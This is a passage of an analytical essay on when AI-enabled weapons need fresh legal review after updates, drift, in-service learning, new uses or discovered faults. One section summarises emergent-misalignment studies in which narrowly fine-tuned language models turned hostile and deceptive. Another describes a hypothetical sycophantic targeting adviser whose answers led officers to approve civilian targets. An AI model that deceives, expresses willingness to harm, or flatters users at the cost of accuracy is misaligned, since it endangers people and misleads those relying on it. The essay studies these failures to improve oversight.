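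The platform can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to performance. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the products it bought for any lawful purpose. It designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its models from all national security systems. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled those actions illegal. Any tool built on the removed models would have needed a substitute model, which might behave differently even if the tool kept the name, interface and task it had at review.

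### Narrow retraining with wide effects

A series of experiments on large language models, which generate text and power chatbots, shows why engineers who retrain a model for one purpose may need to test more than whether it got better at that purpose.

Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small specialised dataset. The dataset paired requests for computer code with answers containing security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements of willingness to harm people. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

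*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from the effect of retraining itself. They gave the models 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three completions of each. One model trained on secure code completed that sentence with "end the friendship", while its counterpart trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

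The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but only some of the open models showed it. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of the 12 open models with two random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three more showed it with only one. For those three, the same model, data and settings gave a significantly worse result with one seed but not with the other. The experiment did not test weapons in the field, but it means a reviewer cannot assume that training a model again with the same data and settings will produce an equivalent one.

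Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger than bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found more misalignment after training on incorrect advice than after training on insecure code. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, which is awkward because people are less likely to notice subtle errors when they check the training data. Several later experiments found large effects outside the subject of the training:

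| Work | Training material | Result on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) | Risky financial data | Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%; a separate honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% |
| *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) | Wrong advice on cars, careers or education | Over 40% misaligned, from a model that had given over 95% aligned answers |
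| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) | Narrow medical, finance and sports data | 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% misaligned, on 168 prompts with eight answers each |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the questions and scoring differ. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original work reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

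Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues built a larger test to address this problem (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). It has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and leaves out items on the subject of the retraining. They applied it to eight open models and 13 training datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had worsened, so a reviewer who saw only that rate would not know whether a model had become more deceptive or more discriminatory.

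When they trained models on the same questions with good answers, the effect was close to zero, so the content of the answers seems to matter more than retraining itself. Mixing ordinary material into the training data may also help. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six narrowly fine-tuned models showed a significant effect, at 18%. Schreiber and Goldstein could often avoid the effect by stopping training earlier. In five of the seven affected training runs on open models, they found a point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the task and did not yet show the effect, but they had to test behaviour unrelated to the task to find it.

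These experiments are a poor basis for predicting the effects of military updates, because the researchers used bad data on purpose. Their models also produce text, so the results provide little evidence about an image classifier in a missile. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a defence ministry might cause similar damage by training a model to refuse fewer requests, but these experiments did not test that. The experiments do show that a supplier's report of better performance on one task is weak evidence that a language model's other behaviour has stayed the same. This matters most for decision-support systems, where a model retrained to summarise intelligence faster might also propose targets.

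### Drift when the model stays fixed

In drift, the readings change while the decision boundary stays fixed. Suppose the ground vehicle's model is frozen as delivered. A particular type of tank contributes 4.6, which with the bias of −4.0 gives an output of 0.65, so the vehicle reports it. If the crews then hang heat-absorbing nets over their engines, the contribution falls to 3.7 and the output to 0.43, so the vehicle misses the tank. A farm vehicle's contribution can rise, for example if farmers weld metal plates to their tractors for protection.

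Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the term "brittleness" for the often rapid fall in an AI model's performance outside its training conditions, including after changes that a human would expect to be irrelevant. Their example is a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A person would often cope with such changes. They explain qualitatively why a drop in performance is likely, but don't estimate how large it would be for any fielded weapon.

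Reviewers can anticipate seasonal drift, for example by asking in summer how the system will perform in snow. Drift caused by an enemy is harder to foresee because the enemy may be looking for whatever makes the system fail. Kwik describes evasion attacks, in which an adversary designs inputs that a model will misclassify. The attacker needs to find only one weakness, and the defender can't fix it without knowing about it. Kwik concludes that even a careful force may be unaware of a weakness its enemy is already exploiting.

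The armed forces can also cause something similar to drift. If a depot replaces a worn camera with a newer one that has sharper colours, the classifier receives different input from the same scene. The technicians may see the job as routine maintenance, and an engineer who checked only the model would find that it and its version number had not changed.

### A new use for the same system

A weapon's use can change when it is sent to a different country or deployed in different numbers. Kwik notes that drones in a swarm may each follow simple instructions and still behave unpredictably as a group. If the reviewer saw tests with five drones and a commander launches fifty, she has no direct evidence of how fifty interact, even though the drones themselves are unchanged.

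Moving a model between services often means both retraining it and using it for a new task. Courtney gives the example of a Navy model trained on sonar recordings made at sea. The Army couldn't use it without further training on Army data, and the two services may label and store their data differently. The Army might then receive a model with a familiar name and a good record, even though the Navy tested it with different parameters and on a different task.

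General-purpose language models are especially easy to put to new uses. A chatbot that drafts supply plans will usually also answer a question about which building to attack. Vincent reports that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil includes "custom GPTs", versions that users set up with their own instructions. The Pentagon presents the product as support for administration, planning, policy and logistics. It is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, which limits what staff may enter but does not by itself limit what they do with the answers. A staff officer could turn an administrative tool into a crude targeting adviser in an afternoon, perhaps without thinking of it as a new capability.

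People can also come to rely on a system differently. Officers who spent five minutes checking each proposal in the first month may spend thirty seconds by the sixth, because the proposals have usually been right. If the review was based on five minutes of checking, the shorter check is a change of use, even though nobody ordered it.

### New knowledge about an unchanged system

Kwik divides changes into factual and epistemic transformations, a division that cuts across the other four kinds of change. In a factual transformation, the system or its environment observably changes after fielding. His main examples are in-service learning and adaptive enemies, and updates also belong here. In an epistemic transformation, people's understanding changes but the facts do not. He illustrates this with two invented cases.

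One example is a drone whose classifier misread regional clothing from an untested angle. The classifier had this flaw from the start, and the operation revealed it.

The other is a targeting adviser, a large language model with a chat interface that helped officers analyse possible targets. It had performed reliably in tests and earlier deployments. After a month of use, a non-governmental organisation revealed that many of the targets officers had approved were civilians. The officers were under pressure and had worded their prompts urgently, without realising that this mattered. The urgent wording made the model favour speed over accuracy, an effect that even its engineers had not known about.

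The answers changed with the wording of the prompts, not through in-service learning. A prompt is an input, and a frozen model can give different answers to a calm question and an urgent one. Kwik says the model had always been able to react this way. The pressure also delayed the discovery, since officers hurrying to the next attack were unlikely to go back and check the last one.

The drone fits Kwik's category well, but the targeting adviser fits less neatly. Kwik says that neither the system nor the environment had changed, yet the officers' prompts apparently differed from those in the tests and earlier deployments, where the model had worked well. Someone could reasonably call this drift in the inputs. The right description depends on what the review covered. If it covered use by officers under severe time pressure, only the knowledge was new, but if it covered calm analysis at headquarters,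 the conditions had changed as well.

The choice affects how early anyone could have noticed the problem. A technician who compared prompts from the field with those in the tests would have seen more urgent wording before the first wrong strike. That kind of comparison would not have revealed the drone's flaw, because the test set already included people in local dress. Finding that flaw would have required a test from the right angle or a report of harm.

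Kwik treats the adviser's behaviour as practically unknowable at the time of the review. He thinks testers might have found it by simulating a stressful operation, but adds that people who know they are in a simulation may write differently from officers in a war. His view seems right for the first army to have such an accident. But he also classes the behaviour as sycophancy, a tendency of language models to adapt their answers to the user, which is one of the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measure. A reviewer examining a similar adviser today could have the same questions put to it in calm and urgent wording, and compare the answers.

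## When a changed capability must be reviewed again

Article 36 requires a legal review only of a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, and the Protocol does not define "new". Whether a state must review a changed system again therefore depends on when a change makes the system new. Governments and scholars have given at least six answers. The same software update may require a review under British policy but not under US Army policy. Most of the answers also omit at least one common way that a fielded system comes to differ from the version that was reviewed.

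### What "new" can mean

Part of the meaning of "new" is fairly settled. A weapon is new to a state that does not yet have it, however long other armies have used it.

States known to conduct reviews generally accept that some modified weapons count as new under Article 36. Otherwise, a ministry could avoid the article by getting a simple version approved and adding the legally troublesome parts once the weapon was in service. But if every alteration counted, even adjusting a gunsight would require a legal review, and the word "new" would exclude almost nothing.

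The four stages in the treaty, study, development, acquisition and adoption, are all things that a state does. An update fits these stages well enough, since engineers develop the new version and the armed forces adopt it when they install it. In-service learning fits poorly, because nobody adopts each new set of parameters that a vehicle learns. One could argue that the state adopted the ability to learn when it fielded the vehicle, so the original review had to cover everything the vehicle might learn. One could also treat a change that the system makes to itself as a modification like any other, since the ordinary meaning of "modified" does not require a human to do the modifying and the risk to civilians is the same either way. The two readings are compatible, but a state that relies on the first reading needs a very thorough original review.

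### How the tests are worded

The test in Lawand's 2006 ICRC handbook covers both a weapon "modified in a way that alters its function" and one that "has already passed a legal review but that is subsequently modified". The second part has no threshold. Taken literally, it would require a new review after any modification of a reviewed weapon, and the words about function would matter only for weapons that had never been reviewed. Lawand may not have intended anything so strict, but people often quote only the part about function, which makes the test much narrower than the one she wrote.

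In *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), the UK Ministry of Defence promises further review after "any change in a systems' use or capability". This promise has no threshold either, although the ministry says more tentatively elsewhere in the document that novel uses of existing equipment "may" need review. For items outside the duty, such as a new tactical radio, its lawyers write a "non-review", a recorded decision that no review is necessary. Even then, they consider whether the item affects a larger system's performance enough for that system to need a review, so a better camera might lead to a fresh review of the drone that carries it.

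Belgium's rule calls for a new evaluation when relevant information becomes available, whether or not anyone has changed the weapon. Its drafters may not have been thinking of weapons already in service.

The Pentagon's law of war directive, 2311.01, requires legal reviews of all new or modified weapons. The Army's own rule is narrower. Andrew McKee, the senior lawyer for the US Army in Europe and Africa, and Christina Colclough, who teaches law at West Point, summarise it in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. If soldiers alter a weapon already in service and the alteration "substantially changes its intended use, or anticipated effects", the first legal opinion stops being valid and the Army's lawyers must review the weapon again. "Effects" could mean only what the warhead does to people and buildings, or it could also include whom the system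 ends up hitting. The two meanings hardly differ for a rifle, but they may lead to opposite answers about whether an altered autonomous weapon needs a new review.

Buchan requires a "material change" and says that each case depends on its facts. He says a lighter drone needs no new review because the change does not materially affect what the drone can do. In practice, his test is close to the first half of Lawand's sentence.

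Some legal scholars have proposed a test for weapons that learn in service, which separates optimisation from modification. Optimisation means getting better at a fixed goal. A gun that locates and shoots vehicles might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving one, and its job would stay the same. Modification is a more extensive change. The proposal also sets a legal limit, because otherwise almost any change that helped the gun hit more of its targets could count as optimisation, including learning to fire into crowds. Under this limit, an improvement can go without a new review only if it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. For example, the gun must not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than the original review considered, even if it would destroy more tanks that way. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or changes the type of risk, needs a new review.

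The added condition almost entirely determines which changes need review. A reviewer could ignore goals and ask only whether the system is now more dangerous to civilians than the one she approved. Unlike the other tests, this one treats improvements differently from changes for the worse, which would let armies install protective fixes quickly. The drawback is that somebody must establish that a change is an improvement before exempting it from review, and that may take much of the evidence a review would have needed.

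A recent Pentagon rule on safety reviews of counter-drone equipment also makes repeat review depend on both change and risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, the armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum deals separately with legal reviews, which lawyers are meant to finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

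### What cyber weapons settled about software versions

Lawyers had already faced the problem of changing software in cyber operations. A military hacking tool often has to fit a particular network, and its programmers may have to alter it whenever the defender changes that network. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano examine what reviewers of AI can learn from this experience.

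Vestner and Borgesano take their standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the expert work on cyber operations. It calls for a new legal review after "significant changes" to a cyber weapon, but not after "minor changes" that do not alter its operational effects. Correcting the spelling in a menu would therefore not require a new review, but a two-line patch that lets the tool spread into a hospital's network would. The manual does not bind states, but this distinction seems hard to dispute. The boundary between the two categories is still unsettled, and Vestner and Borgesano concede that it is hard to define in practice. Buchan cites the same manual for his own test, so AI lawyers have partly taken on this problem from cyber lawyers, along with the terms they use.

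The comparison with cyber tools is also limited. Programmers may build a cyber tool for a single operation, so a lawyer can review it while helping to plan that operation. Germany reviews cyber tools this way. A targeting classifier may be used in hundreds of operations over several years, so no single operation's plan would be the natural place to review it.

Comparing two versions also reveals less about a retrained model than about ordinary code. If programmers change two lines of ordinary code, another programmer can read those lines and often work out their consequences. Retraining may slightly alter millions of parameters, and comparing the old and new files would show almost nothing about how the system's behavior had changed. Testing is therefore usually the only practical way to find out whether a retrained model's operational effects have changed.

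### Directive 3000.09 governs a different approval

The most detailed American list of relevant changes is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The list is part of the senior review, in which high-ranking officials decide as a matter of policy whether to approve certain autonomous weapons. That procedure is separate from legal review, so a change on the list does not by itself require a new legal review.

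Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for the Pentagon's AI projects, quotes the clause on variants of an approved weapon. The earlier approval does not cover a variant if any of five things "substantially differ" enough to put it outside what the officials approved:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
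- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from the enemy

The variant then needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding.

The legal review follows separate rules. McKee and Colclough explain that, for legal reviews of autonomous weapons, the directive refers back to the department's general requirements. A change could therefore require new approval from the senior officials without requiring a new legal opinion, or the reverse. Lawyers must still review an armed system that never needed senior approval.

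The clause is better drafted than most of the legal tests. It includes the surroundings and the enemy, and it specifies that the changed system be compared with the scope of the earlier approval. Its weak points are that it uses the word "substantially" and begins with a "variant".

The directive's wording may soon change. In section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to issue an updated directive within 90 days and to review it every year. That does not mean each weapon will be reviewed annually. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which makes the update due by 3 September.

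For now, the directive's 2023 wording is the best available guide. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest version. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. There was no clear public sign of a revised directive by early October, though the department may have issued one with little publicity.

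The memorandum contains no instructions about the variants clause or legal reviews, but one provision could help reviewers. The government must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without official knowledge and approval, "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. But the memorandum does not define "materially", and the supplier may well be the first to decide whether an update is material.

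CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the revised directive adopted that definition, more software could become subject to the senior review and therefore to the variants clause. The separate rules for legal reviews would determine whether lawyers also had to review it.

### Retraining after the enemy puts tyres on tanks

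At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and engineers discussed a case that helps show how the tests differ. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors of autonomous weapons fail to recognise the tanks as military objectives, and engineers respond with a software update. The enemy will presumably then try something else. McKee and Colclough think armies may have to make such updates within hours, and they want the US Army to settle when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review.

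A hypothetical example shows why a lawyer might care. Suppose that in tests, the original model wrongly reports 10 of 1,000 civilian objects as tanks. Twenty of the 1,000 objects have tyres on them, such as lorries carrying old tyres to a dump and heaps of animal feed under plastic sheets held down by tyres. None of the 10 errors involves these objects. After retraining, the model makes the same 10 errors and also reports five of the 20 tyre-covered objects as tanks. The overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, which looks tolerable, but the rate for tyre-covered objects rises from zero to 25%. An engineer who tested the update only on tanks would not detect this.

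The first half of Lawand's test requires no new review because the system's function is still to find tanks, but the second half requires one because engineers have modified a reviewed weapon. British policy also requires one, since the purpose of the update is to give the system a capability it lacked. The Army's rule is harder to apply. The intended use is the same, so whether a review is required depends on whether "anticipated effects" include attacks on farms.

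The cyber standard probably requires a review, because an update that makes a weapon strike objects it used to ignore is hardly minor. Buchan's test probably requires one too, but neither of his examples is close enough to this case to be certain. The optimisation test requires a review once somebody has measured the added risk to civilians. Belgium's rule would apply if the test results counted as relevant information, but those results will exist only if somebody tests the model on heaps of animal feed.

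A review need not keep the weapon out of action for weeks. When British forces alter weapons quickly in response to battlefield events, lawyers can give their review orally and follow it with fuller written advice. Even the Pentagon's 10-day review target for counter-drone weapons would be too slow for a force that updates its models every few hours, but advice by phone would be fast enough. However, the lawyer can assess only the tests that engineers have already run, so testing time may matter more than the time needed for legal advice.

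The retrained model and the new countermeasure are both on the list of changes relevant to the senior review under Directive 3000.09. If the officials approved the weapon assuming that the enemy would disguise its vehicles, their approval may cover the tyres. If they assumed undisguised tanks, the updated weapon probably needs their approval again.

### Gradual learning with no update to review

Suppose an armed vehicle adjusts its own parameters a little every day, without anyone installing anything. Its function stays the same, so the altered-function test never requires a review. As McKee and Colclough summarise it, the Army's rule covers modifications that soldiers make, and the vehicle makes these changes itself. A government lawyer could stretch the wording to cover the vehicle, but she would then be filling a gap in the rule as well as applying it.

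Lawand's second half and the British policy have the opposite problem. If changes the vehicle makes to itself count, it has undergone a modification, and perhaps a change in capability, every day since the army fielded it, so the rule would call for a review every day. Reviewers would need a threshold to decide when to hold one, and neither document supplies it.

The material-change and optimisation tests have thresholds, but someone has to measure the vehicle's behaviour to know when it has crossed one. The optimisation test is better for this purpose because it specifies what kind of difference matters.

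The Belgian rule also depends on measurement. If engineers measure the vehicle and find that it now mistakes more tractors for tanks, that finding is relevant information, and the state must evaluate the weapon again. But the state can keep relying on the old approval as long as nobody measures the vehicle, which gives a ministry that wants to avoid another review a reason not to measure. For a learning system, a rule about new information therefore also needs a duty to collect it.

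Directive 3000.09 is unclear on whether a vehicle that keeps changing after fielding must be reviewed again. Its list includes changes to "system algorithms", but engineers commonly distinguish a learning algorithm, which may stay the same, from the parameters it adjusts. It is also unclear when such a vehicle would become a variant of the original.

### An unchanged system in a new region

A military might approve a drone with a frozen image classifier for use on cold farmland and later send it to a desert. The classifier's parameters stay the same. Both halves of Lawand's test, the Army's rule and the optimisation test apply only when the system changes, so none of them covers this move.

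Buchan's test can also apply to a new method of warfare, but he uses that term for general ways of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing, and excludes the particular tactics that soldiers use. Flying the same drone on the same kind of mission somewhere else would not normally be a new method. British policy covers the move if a change of "use" includes a change of place, a natural reading but not the only one. The Belgian rule applies if the army learns something about the desert that bears on the original finding, for instance that local water tankers look like fuel trucks from the air.

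Directive 3000.09 expressly lists operating environments, but it would be odd to call an identical drone a variant because it is used in a new environment. Tradewind AI's checklist is broader, stating that changes in a system's "context of use" can require the formal review process to start again.

The gap in the legal tests may be smaller than it looks. If the reviewer approved the drone only for farmland, the army has no approval to use it in the desert, whether or not the drone is new. This works only if the reviewer wrote the limit down. A commander can't tell from an approval for "reconnaissance and strike missions" that he has left the conditions in which engineers tested the drone. A reviewer can close much of the gap by stating the tested regions, seasons and altitudes in the approval.

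### A hidden fault discovered in use

In Kwik's example of drones that misread regional clothing from one angle, the drones had the flaw from the start. Nobody had modified them or put them to a new use, and their capabilities had not changed. Only the Belgian rule clearly requires another review in this case. The Army's rule, as summarised, applies only if soldiers have modified something, even though one could argue that the "anticipated effects" have changed because the Army's lawyers now anticipate deaths they did not expect before.

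Once engineers repair the fault, several of the tests may require a review because the repair is a modification, but that review would be of the repaired version. Between the discovery and the repair, soldiers are still flying drones with a known defect, and nobody has a reason under these tests to reopen the approval. That period could last for months if the engineers have to collect new training images first. Commanders have their own legal duties when they learn of a danger to civilians, but a reviewer could restrict every drone in the force at once.

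A rule about new information also needs limits. If the reviewer accepted an error rate of 1%, a report of one error in 100 adds no new information. The same error rate would be informative if all the errors involved people in one style of clothing, because the reviewer may have assumed that errors would be roughly random. The relevance of new information therefore depends on what the reviewer originally assumed, and later readers can judge it only if the reviewer recorded those assumptions.

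The table below gives the results for all four cases. The last row covers policy approval, which does not affect whether the law requires a review.

| Test | Retraining for tyres | Gradual learning | New region | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC handbook: altered function | No | No, while the function stays the same | No | No |
| ICRC handbook: any later modification | Yes | Yes, if self-made changes count | No | No |
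| UK: any change in use or capability | Yes | Almost constantly | Yes, if "use" includes place | No |
| Belgium: new relevant information | If tests reveal a problem | Only if someone measures | If the region reveals something relevant | Yes |
| US Army: substantial change in intended use or effects | Depends on "effects" | Not on the literal wording | Not on the literal wording | No |
| Material or significant change | Probably | Once the total is large enough | Usually not | No |
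| Optimisation or modification | If risk to civilians rises | If risk to civilians rises | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09: senior review | If outside the approved scope | Unclear | If the drone counts as a variant | No |

No single legal test handles all four well. The British and Belgian rules together come closest, since one covers changes in the system and its use and the other covers changes in what people know. One objection is that lawyers would have too many trivial updates to review. With something like the British non-review, a lawyer could deal with a corrected menu in a short written decision and save the full review for changes that affect targets. That would still take staff time, and it would work only if engineers told her about the updates.

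### Why small changes need a fixed point of comparison

Any test with a threshold is meant to leave some changes unreviewed. But if an army compares each version only with the one before it, small changes can add up to a large one that is never reviewed.

Suppose a ministry decides that an update needs no legal review if it raises the rate of false target reports by a tenth or less. The reviewed model wrongly reports 1% of civilian objects as targets. If every update uses the whole allowance, the rate after $n$ updates is

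$$e_n = 1\% \times 1.1^n$$

The error rate rises from 1% to 1.1% after one update, 2.1% after eight and 9.8% after 24, which takes two years if updates are monthly. In tests on 10,000 civilian objects, the reviewed model would have made 100 errors, and the current one makes about 985. No update broke the rule, and no lawyer has looked at the system since the first review.

This is the worst case the rule allows, not a forecast. Suppliers generally try to reduce errors, and some updates would lower the rate. But a supplier working on another problem, such as missed tanks, may accept a few more false reports with each update in order to find more tanks. The overall score could then improve with every update while the risk to civilians grew. To catch this, an army would have to track false reports separately from missed targets, and preferably for particular groups of objects too, as the tyre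 example suggests.

The solution is to compare every version with the reviewed baseline. If the ministry allows a total rise of one tenth, the second update exceeds the limit, because the rate reaches 1.21%. If it allows a doubling, the eighth update exceeds the limit. The ministry can argue about how generous the limit should be, but the limit doesn't shift with each update.

A fixed baseline also makes the change much easier to detect. Suppose engineers want an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, and accept a 5% chance of announcing a change when there is none. A standard approximation for the number of civilian test images they need for each version is

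$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Testers need about 163,000 images per version to distinguish 1% from 1.1%, but only about 100 to distinguish 1% from 9.8%. If an army compares each version with the previous one, most of its tests will be too small to detect the difference, and it may honestly report "no significant change" 24 times in a row. Comparing each version with the baseline makes the change easier to detect as it accumulates. Small early changes would still be hard to detect, so a ministry with a strict limit would need very large tests.

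Some existing rules already support the right comparison, which is between the changed system and the one last reviewed. Directive 3000.09 measures a variant against what the senior review approved. The Army's rule concerns changes that invalidate the "original legal opinion", which suggests the same comparison. Buchan does not say whether a change must be material when measured against the last version or the last review, and his test works well only if it means the last review. British policy, taken literally, avoids the problem of accumulating changes because every change in capability leads to further review. But the problem would return if lawyers dealt with small updates through short written decisions, since 24 reasonable decisions could still add up to an unreviewed weapon. Each decision would have to measure the change against the last full review.

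When a lawyer reviews the system again and approves it, its performance at that review becomes the baseline for the next comparison. If she accepts a doubled error rate each time, the rate could reach eight times its original level after three approvals. This is less worrying than the same rise without any review, because someone has considered the risk at every step, but she should see the figures from the first review as well as the latest.

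Changes in use can accumulate in the same way. Each month, an army may move a drone to a slightly drier area or let officers spend a few seconds less on each check. A reviewer can still compare the present conditions with those in the original approval, even though these changes do not multiply neatly like error rates. She needs a good record of that approval to do so. British reviewers use footnotes in their advice to list the documents and test results they received, so that a later reader can see which information supported the conclusion.

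With an AI model, the armed forces also need to keep a working copy of the reviewed version, because engineers may later want to run it on images that weren't available at the time of the review. If the model belongs to a commercial supplier that withdraws old versions, the contract has to provide for keeping this copy before the supplier withdraws the reviewed version.

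## How far test evidence carries forward in time

Most of what a reviewer knows about an AI model comes from tests that engineers ran before she approved the system, on one version and in conditions they chose. How long her approval remains reliable depends on how much those results still apply to the system in use.

Suppose a drone carries a frozen image classifier, and testers show it 3,000 civilian vehicles. (The numbers for this drone are illustrative throughout.) It reports none of them as a military target. People may take this result to support any of three claims:

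1. This version passed these tests.
2. Its error rate in conditions like these is below a stated bound.
3. The armed forces' future use of it will be lawful.

The test log establishes that the version passed. Statistical analysis of the log can bound the error rate, but whether future use will be lawful depends on legal judgement and on facts that no test log contains.

### From a clean test to an error rate

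If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\%$$

If the true rate of wrongly reported civilian vehicles were above 0.1%, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no errors. The test cannot show whether the rate is zero or just under 0.1%. At 0.1%, a fleet of drones that looked at 50,000 civilian vehicles would wrongly report about 50 of them.

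Any errors during the trials raise the bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control software that learned by trial and error, uses the exact formula for any number of failures. By that formula, one error in 3,000 trials gives a bound of 0.16%, and two errors give 0.21%. The method also separates the confidence level, which describes the estimate's uncertainty, from the failure rate people are willing to accept. More trials can tighten the bound, but they don't determine how many errors a ministry should tolerate.

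The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and testers can easily miscount independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 pictures are 100 video frames each of 30 vehicles. If the classifier treats all the frames of a vehicle alike, the testers have effectively run 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%, even though the test report might list 3,000 images with no errors.

Independence is harder to achieve with AI agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that each step an agent takes affects the next, so an early variation can change the whole run. They add that correlated errors can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is, even if the estimated error rate is about right.

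### Why an error rate does not settle the legal question

The law of war sets no permitted error rate. A classifier that wrongly reports 0.1% of civilian vehicles as military might be lawful to use if an officer checks every report against other intelligence, but unlawful in a crowded town if the drone fires on those reports without a check. Proportionality also depends on the military advantage of the particular attack, which a test on vehicle pictures can't measure.

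*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021), a journal article that Tobias Vestner co-wrote before his Lieber Institute piece of the same title, argues that the technical and legal assessments merge because engineers have to translate the law into specifications that an AI system can follow. This seems right about writing the specification, since an engineer who decides what counts as a "civilian vehicle" in the test set has made a legal choice, perhaps without a lawyer present. The argument is less convincing about interpreting the result, because someone still has to decide whether a bound of 0.1% is good enough for a particular use, and repeating the test can't settle that.

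### Why the bound applies to one version

If engineers retrain the model, the 3,000 test results apply only to the earlier version. Retraining may not produce an equivalent model, even with the same data, so the old bound does not apply to the new version.

Test results for one component may not carry over to a larger system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time using either of two language models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. Because the attacker was trying to cause harm, the result is a poor forecast of how an ordinary military system would behave. But it does mean that a ministry replacing one model inside a targeting tool should test the whole tool again, even if the new model did well by itself.

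### Why it applies to one set of conditions

Testers can fire a shell at 10 and 30 degrees Celsius and use physics to estimate its range at 20, but they may not be able to estimate a trained classifier's performance between test conditions in the same way. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), machine-learning components may have no physics model that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers have to examine the whole system across many conditions. The guidebook puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, background objects, enemy actions and other factors in the billions to trillions; testing one billion of them at one per second would take about 32 years.

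Testers therefore have to sample, usually with statistical designs that choose a small number of well-spaced test points. This works if performance changes smoothly between those points. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises that AI may need test points that are closer together and cover a wider range, because its behaviour can change sharply with its surroundings.

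A change in the mixture of conditions can be enough to spoil an estimate. Suppose the drone's classifier wrongly reports 0.05% of civilian vehicles in open country (setting A) and 2% in villages (setting B), where walls and awnings hide parts of them. If a fraction $w$ of the vehicles it sees are in villages, its overall error rate is

$$e = (1-w) \times 0.05\% + w \times 2\%$$

| Open country : villages | Overall error rate |
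|---|---|
| 98 : 2 | 0.089% |
| 70 : 30 | 0.635% |

If the front line moves towards the villages, the error rate rises sevenfold even though the model hasn't changed. A reviewer could have predicted the new rate before the drones moved if she had received an error rate for each setting, but not from the overall figure of 0.089% alone.

*CUBICS* (2026) applies the same idea to self-driving cars, estimating a separate failure probability for each type of situation. It draws on an older principle in software reliability, that engineers should weight reliability claims by how people actually use a system.

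Separate error rates for each setting require many more trials. If testers divide 3,000 trials among settings in proportion to expected use, only 60 take place in villages. If the true error rate there is 2%, the testers have a 30% chance of seeing no village errors. Even 60 error-free trials support only an upper bound of 4.9% on the village error rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% in every setting would take 3,000 error-free trials in each, or 30,000 for ten settings.

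Someone also has to judge whether the test images resemble the coming war. According to the Pentagon's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, measures of this are generally lacking, and evaluators will probably have to rely on expert judgement during early development. Soldiers also find uses that nobody tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could adjust their technique, but an autonomous system would have to handle the new task by itself, so the old test results would be much weaker evidence of how it would perform.

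### The cost of testing every new version

If the classifier's supplier sends an update every week, repeating the 3,000 trials for each update adds up to 156,000 trials a year. That may be manageable with stored images, but hardly with real drones flown over a test range. Reusing the same 3,000 images is also a problem because engineers who see the results every week will gradually choose versions that do well on those images.

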